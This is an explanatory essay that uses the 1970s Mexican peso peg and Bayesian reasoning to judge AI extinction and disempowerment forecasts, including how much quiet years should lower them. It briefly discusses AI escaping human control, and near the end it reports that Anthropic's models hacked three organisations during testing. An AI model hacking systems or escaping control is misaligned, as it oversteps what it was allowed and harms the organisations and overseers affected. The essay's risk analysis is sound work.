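# Judging catastrophic AI risk claims when the decisive event has not yet happened

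## The peso problem and its likeness to AI catastrophe claims

In economics, the peso problem is the difficulty of judging forecasts that allow for a rare, large event when that event does not occur in the period studied. The name comes from the Mexican peso, which investors priced for years in the 1970s as if the government might suddenly cut its official value. The investors looked mistaken until the government made the cut in August 1976.

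Forecasts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) raise a similar difficulty. Some researchers put the chance of human extinction, or of people permanently losing control of their future, at one in ten or even one in two. Others dismiss such numbers. The event that would settle the dispute has not happened, and it is hard to know how much its absence so far should count for either side. Mexico is a good place to start because the event did happen there and the arithmetic is short.

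### A peg that held for 22 years

From April 1954 the Mexican government held the peso at 0.08 US dollars, or 12.5 pesos to the dollar. This arrangement, called a peg, could last as long as the central bank had enough dollars to buy the pesos people wanted to sell.

In May 1972, during the peg's last years, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange listed a peso futures contract, according to FX Markets' *Mexican Central Bank Lifts Bar To CME's Planned Peso Futures*. A futures contract sets a price now for something to be delivered later. If everyone had been sure the peg would hold, a peso for delivery in a year should have cost 0.08 dollars. In the mid-1970s it cost 2.6 to 2.7 per cent less. A trader could buy at the discount, wait a year, sell at the official rate and keep the difference. This worked every year that the peg held, so in those years the futures price was consistently too low as a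 forecast.

There were still reasons to worry. Time's *MEXICO*, a report from the week the peg ended, lists a trade deficit of $3.7 billion in 1975, inflation stuck at 15 per cent a year, foreign debt of $13 billion and months of devaluation rumours. The editorial *La devaluación del peso mexicano* (1976) says senior officials had repeatedly denied those rumours. It also argues that the rate of 12.50 had been growing more artificial for years because prices were rising faster in Mexico than in the United States.

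On 31 August 1976 the government let the peso float, leaving supply and demand to set its price. Within days a dollar bought more than 20 pesos. Time calculated the effect on an American who had put $2,000 into a 25,000-peso bond at 12 per cent. At 20 pesos to the dollar, the principal fell to $1,250 and the yearly interest fell from $240 to $150. The $750 loss of principal equalled a little over three years of the old interest, but only the part of that interest above what an American account paid had compensated the investor for the risk.

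### The arithmetic of a one-sided record

A probability is a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain) that expresses how likely something is. Write *p* for the probability that the government devalues within the year. The formula in Lizondo (1983), in *Foreign exchange futures prices under fixed exchange rates*, then gives the rate that a sensible trader should expect a year ahead:

expected rate = (1 − *p*) × old rate + *p* × devalued rate

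The expected rate is a weighted average of two possible outcomes and equals neither. Suppose the probability of a devaluation, *p*, is 7 per cent, and a devaluation would take the peso from 0.08 to 0.05 dollars. The expected rate is then 0.93 × 0.08 + 0.07 × 0.05, or 0.0779 dollars, which is 2.6 per cent below the peg.

| What happens | Chance | Actual rate | Forecast | Error (actual minus forecast) |
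|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 93% | 0.0800 | 0.0779 | +0.0021 |
| Devaluation | 7% | 0.0500 | 0.0779 | −0.0279 |

The forecast is slightly too low in every quiet year and too high by about thirteen times as much in a devaluation year. Weighted by their probabilities, these errors cancel exactly, so the forecast is unbiased. But anyone who examines a run of quiet years finds only the small errors, all in the same direction. Following the economist William Krasker, Blanco (1986) makes the same point in *The Term Structure of the Futures Exchange Rates*: under a fixed rate, forecast errors keep the same sign until a devaluation occurs, when the sign reverses.

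In practice, the errors cancel only over many devaluations. If the chance of a devaluation is 6 per cent a year, an observer would have to watch for about 48 years to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one. Estimating the true frequency to within roughly a third would take about nine devaluations, or 150 years, and no government's exchange-rate policy stays the same for that long.

The formula can also be used to estimate *p* from the discount. The discount equals *p* times the size of the expected fall, so dividing the discount by the fall gives *p*. The peso fell from 0.08 to 0.05 dollars, a drop of 37.5 per cent. Economists often measure such changes in natural logarithms, which treat a fall in the peso and the matching rise in the dollar as changes of equal size. On that scale the fall was about 47 per cent. A discount of 2.6 to 2.7 per cent therefore implies a devaluation probability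 of about 7 per cent a year using the ordinary percentage fall, or about 6 per cent using the logarithmic one.

This calculation relies partly on hindsight, since nobody in 1975 knew how far the peso would fall. Had traders expected a drop of only 20 per cent, the same discount would imply a probability of 13 per cent, and we cannot work out both the probability and the size of the expected fall from a single price. The calculation also ignores any risk premium. People holding pesos may want compensation for the risk of devaluation, on top of the average loss they expect. If a third of the discount was a risk premium, the implied probability drops to about 4 or 5 per cent.

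A figure like "6 per cent a year" is a hazard rate, which is the probability that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened so far. At 6 per cent, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 0.94, and the chance of getting through two is 0.94 × 0.94, or 88 per cent. A trader who was exactly right about the danger would therefore still have an 88 per cent chance of seeing no event in two years. The chance of 22 quiet years is 0.94 to the power of 22, or about 26 per cent, which is fairly low but not low enough to make such a run surprising.

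The 22-year figure assumes that the hazard was constant, which it probably was not. Futures prices exist only for about the last four years of the peg, and the strains that Time described had built up late. Blanco estimated changing devaluation probabilities from Mexican economic data and peso futures between 1973 and 1981, and found that they peaked before the devaluations. For the spring of 1976, the estimate approached certainty as the horizon lengthened to nine months. This is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because Blanco had changed the model after an earlier version, written with Peter Garber, put the peaks during the devaluations instead of before them.

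The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a quiet spell counts against the worried trader. It is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival. If a calmer trader puts the hazard at 1 per cent a year, two quiet years have a probability of 98 per cent on the calm view and 88 per cent on the worried one, a ratio of 1.1 in favour of calm. This is very weak evidence, since a ratio of 1 would be no evidence at all. A devaluation in any given year is six times as probable on the worried view, and it would take about 35 quiet years to offset the evidence from one.

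### Who noticed, and what Obstfeld made of it

Nobody is sure who coined the phrase "peso problem", but economists usually credit Milton Friedman, who noticed in the 1970s that Mexican bank deposits paid much more interest than comparable American ones and attributed the gap to fear of a devaluation. Kenneth Rogoff wrote the first empirical work on it, in an unpublished 1977 paper and then in a doctoral dissertation. Lewis (1991), in *Was There a "Peso Problem" in the U.S. Term Structure*, also names Rogoff as the first to point out the effect. Krasker introduced the term to the journals in 1980, in an article on testing whether currency markets are efficient, meaning roughly that prices already reflect what people know and leave no predictable profit.

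*Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior* (Obstfeld, 1987) gives the definition that has held up best. A peso problem arises when market forecasts reflect the possibility of major events that are rare in the data available to the researcher. The forecasts can be reasonable when traders make them and still look biased afterwards. Obstfeld calls the difficulty "essentially one of small-sample inference". On this account, the statistical test may also be sound, but it relies on results that hold for large samples, and the researcher has applied it to a small one. The remedy would be data on many similar episodes, including some in which the feared change did happen.

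In Obstfeld's illustration, which involves no devaluation, a US Treasury secretary declares the dollar too strong. Traders mark it down because they expect a policy change, but none comes. They underestimate the dollar again, perhaps more than once, until it becomes clear that the announcements are empty. A researcher with data from only those months would conclude that the traders were irrational.

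Obstfeld also built a small mathematical model in which rational traders forecast worse than guesswork if the sample ends before the event. In each period there is a fixed probability that the money supply jumps permanently, which would make the currency fall. As time passes without a jump, traders expect a smaller one, and this pushes the currency up. They still forecast a fall, however, so the currency moves in the opposite direction from their forecast in each period without a jump.

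Real currencies had shown that pattern. Obstfeld compared the gap between dollar and foreign interest rates with the dollar's movement over the following month, for four currencies from 1975 to 1985. An unbiased forecast would give a coefficient of 1. The estimates were −2.2 for the yen, −1.8 for the German mark, −1.5 for the pound and −0.5 for the French franc. Economists had not agreed whether a peso problem, speculative bubbles or payment for risk explained these estimates, and Obstfeld did not claim that a peso problem did.

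That reticence matters because a market whose fears were groundless would also produce a run of one-sided errors. Calling something a peso problem shows only that the forecasters might have been right. Economists have since devised ways to test explanations that rely on disasters nobody has observed.

### Catastrophe claims about AI

A catastrophe claim here means a statement that AI will, or may with some stated probability, cause mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. People made several such claims in the last months of 2026.

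On 26 November Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, published an open letter to family members. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) quotes its main forecast. Jurkovic thinks that without a substantial, deliberate slowdown of the most advanced AI development, there is about a 50% chance that AI will destroy or disempower humanity by the end of 2030. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) omits the slowdown condition, so a reader who knew only the headline would score the forecast wrongly if a slowdown took place.

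In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports both statements.

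The two numerical claims are far apart when converted to hazard rates. A 50 per cent chance spread evenly over the four years and one month to the end of 2030 is about 16 per cent a year, while 10 per cent spread over a decade is about 1 per cent a year. The peso traders' 6 per cent lies between them. An even spread is probably wrong for both claims, and clearly wrong for Hubinger's. He considers existing models a "low" risk and expects the danger to come from future systems that improve themselves, according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* On that view, the hazard is close to zero today and rises later, so Hubinger would predict no catastrophe in 2026.

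The opposing camp includes *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a reply to two widely read warnings from that year, *AI 2027* (a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues) and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The paper calls the existential risk thesis a speculative hypothesis amplified by a financial bubble, rather than "a demonstrated probability". If "demonstrated" means that someone has counted how often the event occurs, the standard is too strict. It would have disqualified the peso traders in 1975, when the peg had held for 21 years. Those traders still had evidence from inflation and foreign debt figures, and from the history of other governments' failed pegs. A much better question is whether the people making catastrophe claims have comparable evidence.

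### Where the cases match and where they part

Both kinds of forecast combine a likely outcome in which little happens with an unlikely one in which the loss is enormous. The person giving the warning will therefore usually look wrong, and equally so whether the warning was sound or foolish. Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" leaves up to a 90 per cent chance of a decade without human extinction.

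Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) criticises researchers whose methods leave out rare blowups. Since blowups seldom show up in the data, such a researcher "looks smart most of the time" while being fundamentally wrong. Similarly, an unbroken record of correct reassurance cannot by itself show whether a sceptic about AI catastrophe is right or is in the position of the American bondholder in July 1976.

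In both cases, the danger can also change while the record stays the same. The peso stood at 12.5 to the dollar in both 1960 and 1975, but holding it was probably much riskier in 1975. AI systems have likewise become far more capable during the years without a catastrophe, so those years were not repeated trials of the same experiment.

The largest difference is that devaluations recur, whereas human extinction can happen at most once. The peso collapsed again in February 1982, losing 67.7 per cent according to *Predicting Exchange Rate Crises* (Goldberg, 1990). It collapsed again that August, and the government devalued it once more in July 1985. Goldberg could therefore use a model of how pegs fail to forecast the probability of collapse month by month from 1980 to 1986, and check the forecasts against crises that were not yet in the model's data. Other economists ran similar models on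 Argentina. These repeated crises are the stock of similar episodes that Obstfeld asked for.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* bases its case on that gap. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the past accidents of similar drivers, a set of comparable cases that statisticians call a reference class. The essay argues that no reference class exists for extinction by AI, though it concedes that this is a matter of degree, since choosing a reference class always takes some judgement. The 1954 peso peg was a single case, and a trader had to decide which other pegs resembled it, but there were other pegs to choose from. The peso traders' 6 per cent could therefore be a frequency, the share of years in which pegs like this one fail, and later events could show it to be too high or too low. Jurkovic's coin toss can only be a degree of belief,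 which is how strongly one person expects something after weighing arguments and indirect evidence. Such beliefs can be well or badly founded, but counting past extinctions cannot correct them.

People also survive a devaluation and can reassess earlier forecasts. After the August 1976 devaluation, Rogoff and Krasker could reinterpret the old futures prices. After an extinction, nobody would be left to do this, so people can observe a forecast of extinction failing but never coming true. Disempowerment, the other half of Jurkovic's claim, would leave people alive to notice it, though perhaps unable to do anything about it.

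Peso prices reflected the views of people who stood to lose money if they were wrong. Those prices were fallible, and Truman's *The Mexican Peso Crisis* records that the devaluation of 20 December 1994 surprised financial markets. But each price was a figure tied to a date, it changed as opinion changed, and holding a position cost money. An ordinary market cannot price human extinction, because the winner could not use the payout, so catastrophe claims are mostly made in words. Coxon's "could" fits almost any probability above zero. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent, as reported in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), has no date attached, so there is no year in which it could be judged mistaken. Taleb's complaint about researchers who do not suffer the consequences of their own errors applies to both alarm and reassurance.

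Finally, the two kinds of forecast affect the event in opposite ways. Traders who expect a devaluation sell pesos, which drains the central bank's dollars, and Goldberg notes that such an attack can itself break the peg. People who warn about AI generally hope to prevent what they describe, and Jurkovic's forecast allows for this by applying only if neither governments nor companies slow down. If they do slow down and 2030 passes without a catastrophe, the forecast's coin-toss odds will remain untested. Such a condition is legitimate, but it is one way a claim can become unfalsifiable, meaning that no obtainable observation would count against it.

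## How much a period without disaster should change a probability

When a forecast has a closing date, the probability of the event should fall as that date approaches and nothing happens. The size of the fall depends on *P*, the total probability the forecaster originally gave the event, and *F*, the share of that probability assigned to the time before today. If a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 90 per cent chance of happening within ten years, spread evenly across those years, *P* is 0.9, and after five years *F* is 0.5.

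Imagine 1,000 equally likely courses that the decade could take. On this view 900 of them contain a catastrophe, 450 in the first five years and 450 in the last five, and the other 100 contain none. Five quiet years rule out the first 450. Of the 550 courses still open, 450 end in catastrophe, which is 82 per cent. In symbols, the quiet period removes *PF* from the total and leaves 1 − *PF*. The part of this remainder in which a catastrophe still lies ahead is *P*(1 − *F*), so:

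probability left = *P*(1 − *F*) / (1 − *PF*)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability in the light of evidence, here applied to the absence of a disaster so far. After nine quiet years it gives 0.09 / 0.19, or 47 per cent. The forecaster is still close to even odds after nine-tenths of the danger period because only 100 of the original 1,000 courses were safe, and another 90 lead to disaster in the last year.

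### A real forecast of 10 per cent

Hubinger's estimate in September 2026 was more than 10 per cent within a decade. If we use the lower bound of 10 per cent and spread it evenly, each year to September 2036 carries one percentage point. After one year without disaster, the formula gives 0.09 / 0.99, or 9.1 per cent, for the remaining nine years. The three months from September to early December 2026 lower the probability from 10 to 9.8 per cent.

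Even that drop is probably too large, since Hubinger expects the danger to come from future systems that improve themselves. If only a hundredth of the risk falls in the first year, a year without disaster lowers a 10 per cent estimate to about 9.9 per cent. According to the British radio station Gaydio, Hubinger also wrote that such self-improvement "is happening faster than we thought", which shifts some of the risk to earlier years. The estimate has no breakdown by year, so nobody else can say how much of the risk shifts.

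If Hubinger repeats "10 per cent within the next decade" in September 2027, he could still have updated on the quiet year, because the new decade runs to 2037 and the extra year adds back roughly the percentage point that the quiet year removed. A forecast with no closing date, such as Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent, has no *F*, so nobody can calculate how much a quiet year should change it.

The missing reference class is a problem for the starting figure too. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that many people will hear "10%" from a senior researcher as an expert estimate, although no established field has a track record of predicting such an event. The formula doesn't answer this objection, because it takes *P* as given and turns a groundless figure into a slightly smaller but equally groundless one. But the objection applies equally to a figure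 of 0.1 per cent, and anyone who has to act on the question needs at least a rough figure. Readers can still use the formula to check whether a forecaster's revised probability is consistent with the figures the forecaster chose.

### The letter in the desk

People find this kind of updating hard even when nothing frightening is at stake. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) gave 61 students problems about a missing letter and a late bus. In the letter problem, an assistant puts letters in a desk 80 per cent of the time, in any of its eight drawers with equal probability, and otherwise leaves them somewhere else. Someone looking for a letter opens drawers one after another and finds nothing. The students had to judge how likely the letter now was to be in the desk, and how likely it was to be in the next drawer.

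One later subject, not yet at college, found a neat way to do this. The subject treated the letter as equally likely to be in any of ten places, eight drawers and two "others" outside the desk. Each empty drawer removes one place. After one empty drawer, seven of the nine remaining places are in the desk, so the chance that the letter is there falls from 80 to 78 per cent. After four empty drawers the chance is 67 per cent, and after seven it is 33 per cent. The chance that the letter is in the next drawer rises from 1 in 10 at the start to 1 in 9 after one empty drawer, 1 in 6 after four and 1 in 3 after seven.

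The update formula gives the same answers, with 0.8 for *P* and the fraction of drawers opened for *F*. The 90 per cent forecaster should likewise, without contradiction, grow less sure of the prediction as a whole but more nervous about the next year. The chance of a catastrophe in the coming year rises from 9 per cent at the outset to 16 per cent after five quiet years and 47 per cent after nine.

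Of the 61 students, 35 recognised that the long-term chance falls and 27 that the next-drawer chance rises, but only 12 recognised both, and nobody got a full set of three figures right. About two-thirds of the answers assumed that some number stays fixed. One student insisted that the chance of the letter being in the desk was "80%, and that's it!" Others kept every drawer at 10 per cent and subtracted ten points from the total for each empty one.

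Both mistakes are easy to make with AI forecasts. After five quiet years, a 90 per cent forecast should fall to 82 per cent. Someone who holds the total fixed leaves it at 90, and someone who subtracts nine points a year cuts it to 45. For a 10 per cent forecast, subtraction gives 5 per cent and the formula gives 5.3, so subtraction causes a large error only when the original forecast is high.

Falk and colleagues suspected that the students were overapplying a lesson from statistics courses, that past coin tosses don't affect the next one. The students treated the 80 per cent as a property of the desk, when it described their own knowledge. When the researchers redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, a third of a new group of 54 got the right answer. None of the 54 could then solve the matching problem about waiting for a bus.

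The chance of finding the letter in the next drawer rises only if there is a last drawer. The chapter also describes an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has tried and may open the same one twice. For her, each failure lowers both the chance that the letter is in the desk and the chance of finding it on the next try. After seven failures the letter is still 61 per cent likely to be in the desk, and the chance of finding it on the next try has dropped from 10 per cent to 7.6.

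Hardly anyone believes that an AI catastrophe must happen by the end of the decade or not at all, as a last drawer would imply. A decade is mostly a convenient period to quote. A forecaster who assumed a constant hazard rate, as in the peso example, would reach 90 per cent over ten years with a hazard of about 21 per cent a year, and that rate would stay the same however long the quiet lasted. After five quiet years, the chance of catastrophe in the remaining five would be 68 per cent, not the 82 per cent that the drawer example gives. So *P* alone does not determine how a forecast should change as quiet years pass, and forecasters who publish a total should also give readers some idea of its timing.

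### Doubting the date and doubting the forecaster

The calculations so far assume that the forecaster's view is correct and show what it implies after some of the time has passed. An onlooker may also ask whether to keep believing that view, as the currency traders in Obstfeld's illustration did when they began to wonder whether the Treasury secretary's announcements meant anything.

Answering this question requires a rival view and a likelihood ratio. Suppose a calmer forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe over the same ten years at 1 per cent, also spread evenly. Five years without catastrophe have a probability of 55 per cent if the 90 per cent view is right and 99.5 per cent if the calmer view is right. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.55, and the odds of the worried view against the calmer one are multiplied by that number. The table shows both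 updates, and its last column is for an onlooker who began by thinking the two views equally likely to be right.

| Quiet years | Chance left on the 90% view | Chance in the coming year on the 90% view | Odds of the 90% view against the 1% view, multiplied by | Onlooker's chance of a catastrophe in the years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1 | 46% |
| 1 | 89% | 10% | 0.91 | 43% |
| 5 | 82% | 16% | 0.55 | 29% |
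| 9 | 47% | 47% | 0.19 | 8% |

After nine years, the committed forecaster's probability is 47 per cent and the onlooker's is 8 per cent, and neither has made a mistake. The onlooker's figure falls faster because each year without disaster lowers both the probability implied by the 90 per cent view and the onlooker's confidence in that view.

Arguments go wrong when people confuse the probability of disaster that a view implies with the probability that the view is right. A forecaster may correctly reply to critics that the view still implies an 82 per cent chance of disaster, but forget that five quiet years have nearly halved the odds that the view is right. A sceptic may call the same five years a refutation, but a factor of 0.55 is far too weak to refute the view. It is slightly weaker evidence than a single toss landing heads when the question is whether a coin has two heads.

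When a forecast gives disaster a low probability, a period without one barely changes how much the forecast should be trusted. A decade without catastrophe would multiply the odds of the 10 per cent view against the 1 per cent view by 0.9 / 0.99, or 0.91. If September 2036 arrives without a catastrophe, that alone will give people very little reason to think that Hubinger's 10 per cent was wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* works through an example from the war in Ukraine. One theory holds that each new type of weapon sent there carries a 2 per cent chance of a Russian nuclear strike, and the other that the chance is zero. Someone who starts at even odds and sees three deliveries pass without a strike should move only to 48.5 against 51.5. But if a pundit gives a 90 per cent chance of dictatorship after each election, three normal terms should destroy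 nearly all trust in the pundit. This difference matters a good deal when judging people whose warnings have failed several times, though repetition brings in other considerations too.

Even the tiny updates are real ones. If a catastrophe would raise someone's confidence in the worried view, then its absence has to lower that confidence, at least slightly. Otherwise the person could expect, before looking, to end up more confident whatever happened, and in that case should already be more confident now. (Extinction complicates this, since nobody would be left to record it.)

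The product *PF*, the probability the forecaster gave to the event having happened by now, measures how much its absence should count. If the rival view is that there is no risk at all, a quiet period multiplies the odds of the worried view by 1 − *PF*. For Hubinger's floor after three months, *PF* is about a quarter of 1 per cent, so the odds barely change. For the 90 per cent forecast after nine years, *PF* is 81 per cent, and the odds fall to about a fifth of what they were.

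In a few cases, a period without disaster makes no difference. It cannot test a forecast that placed all the risk later, and it cannot help us choose between two views that made the same prediction for that period. It also has no effect on someone who was certain from the start. Falk and colleagues cite the Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts hides a pearl. With *P* equal to 1, the formula returns 1 however many busts he has smashed. Holmes did find the pearl in the last bust, but if there had been no pearl, he would have stayed certain until he had smashed all six.

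### Counting exposure instead of years

All these calculations need a value for *F*. The easy way to get one is to divide the years elapsed by the years in the forecast, which works if every year is equally dangerous but not if the risk depends on what AI systems can do.

Astral Codex Ten compares the case to a patient who ignores a doctor's advice and takes an untested drug at 100, 250 and then 500 milligrams without harm, but dies at 1,000. The safe doses showed only that doses up to 500 milligrams were not fatal. Suppose the lowest fatal dose is certain to be below 2,000 milligrams, with every value equally likely. Before the patient takes anything, the chance that it lies between 500 and 1,000 is 25 per cent. After the patient survives 500, the chance is 33 per cent. As with the empty drawers, the absence of harm so far makes the next step more likely to be fatal than it seemed at the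 start.

The comparison is less secure on whether any level of AI capability would be fatal. The essay argues that it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500. That is a good reason to expect AI to become dangerous at some level of capability. It is a much weaker reason to expect extinction at some level, and there may be no such level.

The formula can account for growing capability through *F*. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the danger doubles each year as systems improve. If the risk over the ten years is divided into 1,023 equal parts, the first year has 1 part, the second has 2, the third has 4, and so on up to 512 in the tenth. The first five years contain 31 parts, or 3 per cent of the risk, and the first nine contain 511, or almost exactly half. A 90 per cent forecast should therefore fall to just under 90 per cent after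 five years without disaster, and to 82 per cent after nine.

Such a schedule is reasonable if AI keeps improving quickly, but it is also convenient for the forecaster, who risks little for most of the decade. To use it honestly, the forecaster has to state it before the quiet years and revise *F* if capability arrives early. Suppose that by 2028 AI systems can do what the forecaster had expected of them in 2033, and people use them widely without disaster. Much of the exposure expected by 2033 has then already passed, and *F* should rise to match. Anyone who cites fast progress as grounds for alarm because it brings the danger closer also has to accept that it makes each quiet year stronger evidence.

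What to count depends on how the forecaster thinks a catastrophe would happen. If the fear is that a system will escape human control, a sensible unit would be work done by systems able to attempt escape, with enough access and independence for the attempt to matter. Years in which no such system existed would add nothing to *F*. If the fear is that people will use AI to make biological weapons, the relevant exposure is the time malicious people have had access to systems good enough to help them. Nobody keeps these counts precisely, so researchers often use computing power, which is easier to measure, as a rough substitute.

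The choice of unit for counting trials can change an estimate severalfold. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated when researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. The method treats past effort as a series of failed trials. Davidson's central figure for AGI by 2036 was 4 per cent when trials were counted in calendar years, 8 per cent when they were based on years of one researcher's work, and 15 per cent when they were based on computing power. The last two figures are higher because Davidson expected the number of researchers and the amount of computing to grow fast, which would mean more trials in the years ahead. The method deliberately ignores any evidence of how close AI has come to the goal, so the figures are of little use in 2026,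 but the nearly fourfold spread still shows how much an estimate can depend on counting in calendar years.

### Starting from ignorance

Gold complained that nobody has a sound starting figure. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to do without one. In his example, someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of *N* days wants the probability that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that the daily chance is constant but unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at first. Updating on *N* sunrises gives a probability of (*N* + 1) / (*N* + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. It is easy to remember as the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

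If an event has not happened in *n* trials, Laplace's rule of succession puts its chance on the next trial at 1 / (*n* + 2). Davidson counted 64 years of AI research from 1956 without AGI, which gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and 20 per cent for the 16 years to 2036.

Laplace's rule of succession starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so it puts the chance of success on the first real trial at 50 per cent. Applied to AGI from 1956, with each year as a trial, it gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years. Davidson notes that this is absurd for an ambitious research project. If each trial is a month instead, the ten-year figure rises to 99 per cent.

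The rule is no better for catastrophe. If the 70 years from 1956 to 2026 count as trials without an AI catastrophe, it gives a 12 per cent chance of one in the next ten years. That appears to support Hubinger, but counting only the four years since the public release of ChatGPT in late 2022 raises the chance to 67 per cent. The facts about AI are the same in both calculations, so a rule meant to express ignorance gives forecasts that depend on the chosen starting date.

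To fix this, Davidson chooses the first-trial probability from experience with comparable projects. If that probability is 1 in *N*, and the forecaster gives it the same weight that Laplace gave his imaginary success, then after *n* failures the chance for the next trial is 1 / (*N* + *n*). A run of failures therefore reduces a high starting probability by a much larger proportion than a low one. Davidson's central choice for AGI was 1 in 300, which fell only to 1 in 364 after 64 years of failure. A starting probability of 1 in 10 would have fallen to 1 in 74.

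In 2012, Muehlhauser and Salamon imagined a coin tossed once a year to decide whether AI arrives. If the yearly chance were 10 per cent, the probability of 56 years without AI would be 0.3 per cent. If the chance were 1 per cent, or one in a million, 56 years without AI would be unsurprising, so the record gives little reason to favour one of those two chances over the other.

### A billion harmless conversations

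Doctors meet this problem when no patient has yet died from a new operation. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule of three, a shortcut they took from a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, and *n* is above about 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate is 3/*n*. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate much above 3 per cent, but can't rule out a rate of 2 per cent.

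The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If the chance of the event in each case is *p*, the chance of *n* cases without it is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. For large *n*, this equals 5 per cent when *p* is very close to 3/*n*. At any higher rate, at least one event would have occurred more than 95 per cent of the time.

Suppose that people have held a billion conversations with AI systems and that none has led to a catastrophe. The rule puts the chance of catastrophe per conversation below 3 in a billion. Even a rate that low could leave a high overall risk, because the conversations continue and one catastrophe is enough. At a rate of 3 in a billion, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next billion conversations is 95 per cent. The true rate may well be zero, but the record cannot establish that, even on the generous assumption that every future conversation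 will be like the past ones.

It would be equally wrong to quote 3 in a billion as the risk, since it is an upper limit, not a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule on these grounds, because the overstatement grows when people combine several such figures. If none of ten possible complications occurs in 1,000 operations, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.3 per cent for each, and these add up to 3 per cent. But "any of the ten" has also happened zero times in 1,000 operations, so the rule gives the same 0.3 per cent limit for all ten together, a tenth of the sum.

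The larger weakness is the assumption that every case carries the same risk, independently of the others. A flaw in a model is present in every conversation with it, so a billion conversations with one model are not a billion independent tests. To estimate the chance that a new model will have a catastrophic flaw, each model should count as one case. Twenty models without such a flaw would still be consistent with about 14 per cent of new models having one.

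Tasks also differ. A conversation in which the system can only produce text does not test what it would do with access to other computers. If only 1,000 of the billion gave a system that access, *n* is 1,000 for this danger and the ceiling is 3 in 1,000. For a task that no system has yet attempted, *n* is zero and the rule gives no ceiling. Anthropic has said that its models hacked three organisations during testing, according to a headline that accompanies the report by Huamani of the Associated Press. No number of harmless chats about recipes or homework could have put a useful limit on the probability of such hacking.

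Applying an older system's safety record to a new one requires a judgement about how alike the two are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends building such judgements openly into the starting probability, and warns that upper bounds that look cautious can backfire when people use them in later decisions. Suppose a developer sees a 10 per cent chance that a new system differs from its predecessors in an important way, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster in its first year if it does. Together, those guesses imply a 1 in 1,000 risk of a disaster that year from such a difference. Another ten billion harmless conversations with the older systems would not lower that risk unless they gave the developer reason to think the new system was the same.

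## What repeated false alarms show

Many people who reject catastrophe claims point to earlier warnings that did not come true. According to the blogger algon33, the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared fears of AI doom with old fears about coffee. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) answers talk of a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade with a series of failed prophecies about war. One is Hans Morgenthau's 1979 statement that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear third world war.

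Others cite warnings about AI itself. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that technology executives have spent years announcing mass unemployment and imminent "unimaginable risks", and that "none of that has come to pass." But a forecast can fail only once its deadline has passed. The 2023 extinction warning that Jones links to had neither a date nor a probability, and Hubinger's ten-year forecast was about a month old when Jones wrote. Someone who says "10 per cent within ten years" every January for five years has issued five warnings, none of which can have failed yet.

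### The doctor who warned at every dose

Scott Alexander answers this argument in Astral Codex Ten with a story about an experimental drug. A doctor warns a patient before every dose that it might be fatal. After surviving three doses, the patient calls the doctor a fraud and takes another, which is fatal. Alexander concludes that the doctor made no failed predictions, because each warning said only that the dose might be fatal.

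The doctor should still lose a little credibility. If each step carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster on the doctor's view and none on a rival view, three safe steps lower the probability that the doctor is right only from 50 to 48.5 per cent, as with the weapons sent to Ukraine. Every warning before the last will have seemed mistaken the next day, but if the doctor is right, a disaster is more likely than not to have happened after 35 such steps.

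Alexander admits making the same mistake as the patient. People claimed in 2020 and 2022 that an elderly American politician was developing dementia, but good public performances seemed to prove them wrong, so Alexander ignored the claim when it came up again in 2024. Alexander estimates that about 4 per cent of people that old develop dementia each year, so there was about an 8 per cent chance that the politician had developed it between 2022 and 2024, whatever the motives of the people making the claim.

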